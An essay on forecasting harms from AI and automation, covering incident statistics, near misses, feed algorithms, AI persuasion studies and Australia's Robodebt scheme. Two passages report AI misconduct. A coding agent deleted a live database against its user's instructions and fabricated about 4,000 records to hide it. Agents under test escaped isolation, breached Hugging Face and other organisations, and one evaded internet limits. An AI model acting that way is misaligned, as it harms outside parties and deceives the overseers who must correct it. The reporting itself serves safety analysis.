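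A survey that Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations about their own incidents instead of relying on news reports. Stanford HAI found that 8% reported any incidents in both 2024 and 2025, although the database's count rose by more than half. Among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents may have multiplied within a fairly constant minority of organisations. The survey would miss any incidents that organisations didn't notice or wouldn't admit.

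The kinds of incident have changed too. Williams and Yampolskiy judged that only eight of the 92 incidents in 2021 involved any malicious intent. According to TIME, reports of people using AI maliciously, particularly for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. Before 2023, incident reports most often named autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation systems. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Multiplying the 2021 incidents by the growth in AI would have predicted many accidents but missed most of the fraud.

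### A forecast to 2030

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) makes a formal forecast from a larger source, the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor finds cases automatically through a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The forecast covers incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm). Together these averaged about 20 a month in 2018, passed 500 a month by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024.

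The method was exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level of a series by giving recent months more weight than older ones:

new estimate = *α* × latest count + (1 − *α*) × previous estimate

Suppose *α* is 0.3, the previous estimate was 400 and the latest count is 500. The new estimate is 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 400 = 430. The latest month has a weight of 0.3, the month before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. To predict growth, a forecaster smooths the monthly change in the same way and assumes it will continue. If the smoothed change is 10 a month, the forecast for five years (60 months) ahead is 430 + 60 × 10 = 1,030. If it is 35 a month, the forecast is 2,530. In this invented example, a difference of 25 a month in the recent trend changes the five-year forecast by 1,500.

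Cebrian and colleagues offer three scenarios for 2030. In the worst, AI spreads unchecked and incidents exceed 2,500 a month. In the middle one, regulation slows the growth and there are around 1,000 a month. In the best, strong oversight brings the count below its present level. Smoothing uses only past counts, so it cannot predict the effects of regulation, and the link between each curve and a policy is an added assumption.

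They do have some evidence that intervention can change a trend. Using a collection of more than 1,400 "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards, they compare the trend before June 2023 with the trend after ChatGPT was updated that month. The prompts had been growing more common but became less common after the update, so anyone who extended the earlier trend in May 2023 would have predicted too many.

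The OECD's later counts show incidents still rising, but they can't be used to tell which of the forecast's three scenarios is most accurate. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. Both are far below the 844 of early 2024, which seems to favour the best case, but the figures aren't comparable. Stanford's appear to cover only incidents, without hazards. The OECD's *Event Registry data* also describes a method that the monitor used before November 2024, the month after the forecast's data end. And if 435 is the highest month in a series that goes back to 2020, that series cannot be the one that reached 844.

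Even a perfect count of news stories would partly reflect what editors choose to cover. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes. Some themes gained coverage relative to the others, and some lost it. A theme can lose coverage because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest in it.

### Incidents per unit of use

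None of these counts can show whether AI has become more dangerous to use. If incidents double while use quadruples, each use has become half as likely to go wrong. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this is weak evidence that use has become safer, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

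Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, wanted a rate for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) comparable to road deaths per vehicle mile. No public source gives such a rate, so they built an index of incidents and an index of use, and compared how fast each grew from 2023 to 2025.

The incident index averages four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
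- OpenAI's moderation figures, including its reports of suspected child abuse material
- Anthropic's banned accounts and its reports of the same kind
- lawsuits over generative AI, of which 173 date from the three years

The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users and daily messages, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that models process, and what companies spend on access to models. Company spending has double weight because the other four series mostly reflect consumers. Each series starts at 1 in 2023, so the indices show growth, not absolute numbers.

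By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its starting value. A forecaster in 2023 who knew exactly how much usage would grow, and who assumed incidents would grow in proportion, would have predicted a 19-fold increase in incidents, about five times the actual increase.

Trout and colleagues tested whether the result depended on any one series. When they removed one series at a time, the final ratio ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%, so multiplication would have overpredicted by a factor of three to nine. When they removed two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. In the exception, only the two companies' own disclosures remained in the incident index. The index then rose almost 146-fold, mainly because those series have little or no data for 2023.

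Missing data may matter more than these tests suggest. Removing one of four equally weighted series can raise the average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03. Yet removing the AI Incident Database raised it to 5.94. This is probably because some series have no value for 2023, so removing one also changes the baseline. If so, the size of the fall depends partly on how the analysts handled the gaps.

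The choice of measures makes an even larger difference. Trout and colleagues also compared single series, and the last column below converts their ratios into the error a forecaster would have made.

| Incidents | Use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Multiplication overpredicts by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index, 2023–2025 | Combined index | 3.77× | 19.26× | 5.1× |
| AI Incident Database, 2023–2025 | Company spending | about 2× | 25× | 11.5× |
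| Lawsuits, 2023–2025 | Company spending | about 3× | 25× | 8.3× |
| OpenAI's moderation, 2024–2025 | ChatGPT messages | 5.1× | 5.8× | 1.1× |

In the last row, the only one where both numbers come from the same company, multiplication works almost perfectly. That row covers a single year, and moderation figures depend on how hard a company looks for violations. If OpenAI became better at finding them, the true rate may have fallen faster than the figures show. Still, the best-matched pair gives by far the smallest error, so "five times too many" is a weak estimate.

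Only biases that change over time distort the growth rate, because each series is divided by its own starting value. If the news always misses nine incidents out of ten, the growth rate is unaffected. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the incident rate seem to fall when it had not. Newer "reasoning" models use far more tokens for the same task, which inflates the growth in use and also lowers the apparent rate. Better detection by the companies raises it.

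The paper acknowledges most of its other weaknesses. Three annual data points are too few to establish a trend. The incident index mixes harm that happened, misuse that a company stopped, and claims that no court has judged yet. Most of the usage measures cover consumers, but the paper is about businesses, which have good reason not to disclose their failures. A falling ratio also doesn't show how high the rate was to begin with.

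The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which carried out the analysis and has a commercial interest in a market for AI insurance. Both of the paper's main findings suit the company, because a falling incident rate makes AI look insurable and growing losses make insurance look necessary. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but the paper describes its sources and most of its faults in enough detail for someone to attempt one.

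I don't expect such a repetition to reverse the direction of the result. Use of frontier AI has grown enormously, and no public measure of incidents over the full three years has clearly grown as fast.

### Larger losses

Total harm depends on the size of each loss as well as the number of incidents. The rate of incidents per use seems to be falling, but Trout and colleagues argue that the worst single losses are growing. Their example for 2022 is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. Their example for 2025 is a lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI search invented claims that cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. For 2026 they cite a growing number of lawsuits over deaths, which might each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

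This is another hand-picked list. The largest loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if AI has not become more dangerous. If one incident in 1,000 costs more than $10 million, the chance of seeing at least one that large is about 10% among 100 incidents and 31% among 377. To show that incidents themselves have become more costly, researchers would need the losses from a fair sample of incidents in each year, and nobody has published one.

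A better reason to expect larger losses is still that people are giving AI more to control. A chatbot that answers questions about refunds can cost an airline one fare at a time. Trout and colleagues also describe a coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision. The agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the loss. Each case would count as one incident.

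A 5.1-fold rise in the average loss per incident between 2023 and 2025 would have cancelled the fall in the incident rate, and the simple multiplication would have given the right total for harm. If losses have a heavy tail, a few extreme ones could raise the average that much while barely changing the number of incidents.

### Heinrich's ratio

Forecasters who lack data on disasters often turn to small accidents, which are far more common. The idea comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He claimed that of 330 similar accidents at work, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury.

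Taken as a forecast, the ratio means that a factory with 3,000 no-injury accidents should expect about ten major injuries. Many safety managers also reasoned that preventing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion, but that follows only if small and large accidents have the same causes.

Small accidents can fall much more than major injuries when the two have a different mix of causes. In a hypothetical factory, workers trip 990 times a year and overfill a chemical tank ten times. One of the trips and one of the overfillings each cause a major injury. The managers then install better flooring, which prevents 90% of the trips. Small accidents fall from 1,000 to 109 a year, so the managers expect major injuries to fall proportionally, from two to about 0.2. Major injuries fall only to 1.1, because the flooring doesn't prevent overfilling.

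Critics of Heinrich's ratio often cite the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 workers. During a start-up, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed and ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had made it look safer than it was. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. Earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same unit were a much better warning, although they had hurt nobody.

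So the critics show that a near miss is informative about a disaster that would happen in the same way, not that near misses are useless. When Waymo's taxis drove past stopped school buses, that was good evidence about the risk of hitting a child, but no evidence about the risk that a frozen fleet will block an ambulance.

Some accidents give even less warning. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that certain systems are bound to have accidents because their parts interact in complex ways and a fault in one spreads quickly to others. Each part may work well alone, so a count of faulty parts would miss the danger. They also describe how a good safety record can make an organisation complacent. Staff drift away from the written procedures because nothing bad happens, and they are then unprepared for an emergency, so a long period without incidents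 can help cause an accident.

Engineers saw a mechanical version of this in early adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that while a controller was stable, its inputs varied too little for it to determine the right settings, so the settings drifted. After a long stable period, it would begin to oscillate violently. The oscillation varied the inputs enough for the controller to correct its settings and become stable again. Counting faults during the stable period would have given an engineer no warning of the oscillation.

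Perrow's critics reply that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades without a major accident, through constant training, backup equipment and close attention to small failures. If they are right, near misses are valuable mostly because people can learn from them. But once a near miss leads to a good repair, it no longer reliably predicts future accidents, because the repair changes their rate.

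### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which agents under test reached real systems outside the test. The largest took place from 11 to 13 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

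Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency, harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September.

These cases are hard to count. The agents were communicating with one another, so their decisions were not independent. For a forecast, the attack is therefore closer to one event than to 700, despite the high apparent failure rate of 58% (700 of 1,200 agents). It might get a single entry in an incident database, the same as a chatbot's invented refund policy.

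If we count by event, there are too few breaches to show how often one becomes a disaster. If the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's four cases are five independent breaches, and none was a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a breach becomes a disaster is still about 45%.

The Texas City test, whether a disaster could happen in the same way, is more useful. In the Hugging Face case, the agents went beyond their task, the barriers around them failed, and the company took days to establish what had happened. All three could happen again if more capable agents breached a hospital or a power company. These few breaches are better evidence about that risk than all 362 incidents in the 2025 count, most of which have little to do with it.

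Nobody should multiply the rate of breaches in these tests by the number of people who use AI agents at work, because the tests were unnatural. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation of their hacking skills, and Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly. Multiplying the rate would repeat the mistake of applying OpenAI's error rate on deliberately difficult conversations to ordinary ones. But the unnatural conditions are a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because Press Trust of India reported a related failure on 20 September in a training run, where an agent got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI, which had strengthened its controls after July, stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models.

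Near misses can support a numerical forecast if people record them at each stage. The chance that one test run ends in disaster is

chance of leaving the task × chance that the barriers then fail × chance that nobody then stops the agent in time

If these were one in 1,000, one in ten and one in 100, one run in a million would end in disaster. The figures are invented, and nobody could replace the first with a real one unless companies published the number of comparable runs, including the uneventful ones. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Even with good records, the third factor would be the least certain, because it depends on failures that have hardly ever happened, while every breach that somebody stops in time adds to the evidence about the first two. The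 third factor may also change fastest, since a more capable agent could do its damage in less than the week OpenAI needed to identify its own agent.

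## From social media feeds to persuasive machines

A gradual change in what millions of people believe would never appear in an incident database, because no single event marks it. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media has already caused such a change, and that more capable AI could cause a much larger one. Murray quotes his argument at length in *Algorithms That Change Us*.

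Social media algorithms choose which posts each user sees. Companies typically design them to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what appears. An algorithm can do this by showing people things they like, but Russell argues that it can get more clicks by changing users so that their tastes are more predictable, which makes it easier to choose posts they will click on. He adds that users with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He grants that these algorithms are not very intelligent, but they directly influence billions of people.

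He went further on a World Economic Forum podcast, arguing that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". A feed algorithm, he said, represents a person only as a record of the last 100 or 1,000 posts and whether the person clicked on them. A future algorithm that understood human psychology could change people much more effectively.

Russell's mechanism depends on the number of posts over which the algorithm maximizes clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate user clicks on 10 of every 100 moderate posts, and a committed partisan clicks on 15 of every 100 partisan posts. Turning the moderate into a partisan takes 100 partisan posts, of which she clicks on only 6. An algorithm that maximizes clicks over the next 100 posts will therefore keep showing her moderate ones. Over the next 1,000 posts, however, it gets more clicks by converting her: 141 (6 from the first 100 posts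 and 135 from the other 900) instead of 100.

Russell says that feed algorithms maximise the long-term rate of clicking. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe them as largely choosing items predicted to get views, clicks or watch time, which sounds more short-sighted. A short-sighted algorithm can still change people, but only as a side effect of showing them what they would click on today.

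The argument depends on three claims, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right. The first is that feeds have changed people and their politics for the worse, the second is that they did so because they maximise clicks, and the third is that a more capable system with a similar goal would do more of the same harm. Russell himself told the podcast that the evidence for the effect of feeds was suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies don't share their data.

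### Experiments on feeds

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw. They moved some users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The algorithm had therefore been keeping some bad material out of their feeds. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

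The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, covers two more experiments from the same project. One showed users fewer posts from people who shared their politics, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither changed users' attitudes.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of particular posts and left most of the feed alone. Their 1,256 American participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. The experiment lasted ten days,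 and the feeds were left unchanged for the first three.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other party. Participants rated their feelings towards that party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with three years or a little more of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility.

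Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one group and rose by 23% in the other, yet the estimated shifts in feeling were about equal. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals that run from under 0.2 degrees to more than four, so the true effects may be quite different. Either way, nobody could use them to predict the effect of doubling hostile content.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed before it began. Those in this group who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative opinions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations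 into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on opinions.

The accounts that people followed probably explain much of this asymmetry. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them. Gauthier and colleagues found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people whom the experiment had put on the algorithm than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The experiments with Meta turned the algorithm off for people already used to it, so they could have missed this kind of effect. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that nobody measured. A forecaster who judged the algorithm by what happens when a company removes it would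 estimate that it had no effect.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test across Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives that, for example, raised posts showing compassion or curiosity, or added news from credible outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the alternatives reversed about two and a half years of growth. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side.

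Feeds can change political feelings and opinions within weeks, but the measured changes are small and fit Russell's account only loosely. An algorithm that works by making users more predictable should push people on both sides towards the extremes. X's algorithm instead moved opinions in one direction, mostly among Republicans and independents, and left hostility between the parties unchanged.

### What an experiment on individuals can miss

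OpenAI's count of distressed ChatGPT users had no comparison group. The feed experiments have one, but its members live in the same country as everybody else, which can hide most of an effect.

Suppose feeds have raised partisan hostility by ten degrees. One degree comes from what a person sees in her own feed. The other nine come from politicians, journalists and friends who have all adapted to a world of feeds. If researchers fix her feed, her hostility falls by one degree, because she still hears the same speeches and has the same arguments at dinner. So does the control group, and the nine degrees cancel out:

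measured effect = (own feed + shared effects) − shared effects = own feed

These numbers are invented, but shared effects exist. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Voters who have never had a social media account hear those politicians too. Stray and colleagues could not change what participants saw in phone apps. They expect their alternative rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopts them, since the people who write posts would then adapt. Nobody has tested this, and the adaptation could go the other way, for example if the most hostile users left for another platform and became worse there.

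Other research comes closer to measuring the total effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite substantial evidence that internet access and social media have had important negative effects, and a 2018 experiment in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarisation. But people who quit Facebook lose access to friends, groups and news there as well as the algorithm, so such results reveal little about the algorithm's own effect.

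Feeds could have done great harm through shared effects, but that possibility is not evidence that they did. Shared effects can explain away any null result from an experiment on individuals, so anyone who believes feeds did great harm needs another kind of evidence, such as a comparison of whole regions or countries that got the same feed at different times.

### Clicks as the cause

Making feeds less divisive seems to have little effect on clicks, although it should reduce them if feeds are divisive because they maximise clicks. Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable change in time spent, reposts or likes when they moved hostile posts down the feed. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political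 posts, although politics as a whole got more than other subjects.

Ranking by engagement changes the politics of a feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in X's algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. They add that a feed's effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, so engagement may not fully explain these differences, even on X.

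None of these experiments tests Russell's mechanism, in which the algorithm learns to remake the user. To test it, researchers would need the platform's own logs. They would look for posts that the algorithm showed a user even though she was unlikely to click, and then check whether she clicked more in the following weeks. Russell said on the podcast that even Facebook's oversight board had no access to such data.

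He also said that polarisation was probably a by-product the companies did not intend, and that makers of clickbait and disinformation had exploited it. The Knight First Amendment Institute likewise attributes many of the problems of social media to both design and human behaviour. If maximising clicks is only one of several causes, a better click-maximiser increases only part of the harm, and the rest depends on the people who write the posts.

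### More capable persuaders

Researchers can test the claim about capability more directly by instructing weaker and stronger chatbots to change people's minds and comparing the results. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

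Larger models were more persuasive, but with steeply diminishing returns. If developers multiply the computing power that goes into a model by *k*, the study's best estimate of the gain is

extra shift in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*)

Ten times the computing power adds about 1.6 points, and 100 times adds about 3.2. A model that shifts opinions by ten points today would shift them by about 13 with 100 times the computing power. A forecaster who multiplied persuasion by computing power would predict a shift of 1,000 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Even the small gain is uncertain for commercial models, which showed no reliable link between size and persuasion because each company trains its models differently after the initial stage.

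Later training affected persuasiveness more than size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently equal in scale, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points. The researchers also took a small open model that can run on a laptop and used a second model to pick its most persuasive reply at each turn. This raised its effect from about six points to nine, matching the weaker GPT-4o. A forecaster who watches only the largest systems could therefore miss a persuasive one that almost anybody can afford.

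Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to pack its arguments with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a plain instruction to persuade, but it also made some models less accurate. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

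Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In three of the experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions, and the median length was 14 minutes.

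| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters in the study had several advantages. Four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching may have helped slightly, but the one-point improvement was within the range of chance.

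AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, whose firm had collected for the charity for years.

The debaters did catch up when the researchers slowed the AI down. An ordinary AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion closely. Accuracy hardly mattered, because participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. (The platform also stopped people from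 pasting in prepared text, which made them slower than a real campaigner with a file of good answers.)

These results support Russell's view that more capable systems persuade better, but not his explanation. He expected the danger to come from algorithms that understood human psychology. In the trials, AI's advantage came mostly from producing more claims, and information about the individual hardly helped. The trials didn't fully test his idea, because the models had at most a participant's opinions and nine facts such as age and party, while a feed's algorithm can use years of clicks. The chatbots' explicit goal was also to persuade, whereas a system that maximises clicks would change minds only where doing so brought more clicks.

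### More fakes for the same attention

Before the 2024 elections, many people forecast that AI fakes would mislead voters on a large scale. They reasoned that because AI lets almost anyone produce a convincing picture, voice or article for next to nothing, there would be many more fakes, and many more people would fall for them.

The weak step is assuming that people will see more fakes in proportion to how many are made. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues looked at an average of 158 posts a day on X. If the world produces 100 times as many fakes, they will still look at roughly 158 posts a day, so each new fake they see must displace another post. Demand limits the effect too. Stray and colleagues cite growing evidence that exposure to misleading or untrustworthy content is fairly rare and that most users never encounter it. People who look for such material could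 already find plenty before AI, so extra supply may mostly give the same readers more choice.

People may also discount what they hear from sources they don't know, though participants in the persuasion trials changed their minds after talking to an unnamed stranger. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Trust still helps, since messages from people we already know can be unusually effective.

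These limits explain how many fakes could have changed few votes, but they don't prove that this happened. Counting the fakes can't show how many votes they changed, either in 2024 or in the US midterm elections of November 2026, because the count leaves out who saw them and what those people would have believed anyway. Disinformation that changes no votes can still add to other strains on public institutions. The problem is also changing form. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

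### From one conversation to an electorate

It is tempting to multiply the results of the persuasion trials by a population. AI shifted opinions by 12.9 points in one conversation, so surely it could shift a country by 12.9 points. But most of the country would never have the conversation, and the effect fades. A better estimate is

average shift = share of people who have the conversation × shift that lasts

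In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If a campaign gets 1% of voters to talk to its chatbot ten months before an election, the average shift on election day is 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.019 points, and the simple multiplication is too high by a factor of nearly 700. If the campaign waits until the last day, the average shift is 0.129 points, and the simple multiplication is too high by a factor of 100.

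The 1% figure is invented, and a real campaign might struggle to reach it. Participants in the trials had signed up for paid surveys and earned about £12 an hour, whereas a voter at home can ignore the message or stop reading after a line. Voters who do reply will differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are more interested in politics, and the trials cannot show how the others would have responded. Changing someone's opinion on one policy also doesn't necessarily change their vote, and the other side can use the same technology.

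Cost estimates support the same conclusion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that persuading a voter with a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. These savings would matter to a campaign, but they are far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages. The paper also found that traditional methods were much easier to scale up, and concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies.

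That conclusion depends on reach, and reach is the factor most likely to change. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and no campaign has to find them first. A company that trained a popular chatbot to favour certain positions could reach far more people than any canvassing firm, and could reach them repeatedly. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, level off or fade each time. Russell's example of a feed relies on them adding up, because he thinks each nudge is small but hundreds a day can move a person a long way.

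His argument is therefore strongest as a claim about the direction of the effect. Feeds have had measurable effects on politics, and more capable chatbots are generally more persuasive. The evidence that maximising clicks caused the harm is much weaker. The prediction of "far more" harm also assumes a system with both the reach of a feed and the persuasive power of a long conversation, and no experiment has yet tested that combination. To forecast that harm, researchers would need to know how much time people spend discussing politics with chatbots, whether those chatbots favour one side, and how much of each shift in opinion lasts until the next conversation.

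## Automated welfare decisions: when automation removes the checks that caught errors

The multiplication model would have produced far too low a forecast of mistaken debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the agency was removing the staff who caught mistakes. Welfare debts should otherwise suit the model. They are easier to count than changes in people's politics, because the agency records a name, a date and an amount for each one. A forecaster could check a sample for mistakes, then multiply the error rate by the number of debts the agency plans to raise.

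Robodebt was an automated system for recovering benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, piloted it in 2015, put it fully online in September 2016 and stopped it in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called it "neither fair nor legal".

### How averaging created a debt

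Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight. The tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme got from one to the other:

1. Take the person's income for the year from the tax records.
2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
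3. Compare the average with what the person reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to show it, demand repayment of the benefit they would not have received on the higher income.

In a simplified example with invented amounts, a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. While out of work she claims $550 a fortnight, a benefit that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $150. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing. But her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, and the calculation uses that average as her earnings while she was unemployed.

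| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $1,625 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which would bring her false debt to $6,077.50.

If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, the average would have been exactly right. The method fails for people with uneven earnings, including many people on benefits. A post at Austaxpolicy by a researcher who reported to the Royal Commission singles out students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

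### The work that staff had done

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's account, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff picked about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer reviewed the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Staff used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average matched their real income.

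Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to establish what they had earned in each fortnight. If nobody could establish a person's earnings, the department now raised a debt, where previously it would have had no basis for one.

Gaps in people's pay records were common, because the scheme went back about five years and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Some people never replied because their letters went to old addresses. Others confirmed online that their annual total was correct, with no warning that the department would then average it and charge them. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

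In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department could therefore have expected averaging, which had been used only occasionally, to become the usual method. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Why error rate times volume was too low

After September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) gives a reported error rate of 20%, or around 4,000 wrong notices a week, but such a rate depends on how many mistakes somebody finds. People had paid more than 150,000 debts without any review, according to the legal scholar Darren O'Donovan (The New Daily, 2019), and nobody knew how many of those debts were wrong.

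A better estimate separates the mistake from the failure to correct it:

wrong debts = cases × share in which the person owes nothing × share of those that nobody corrects

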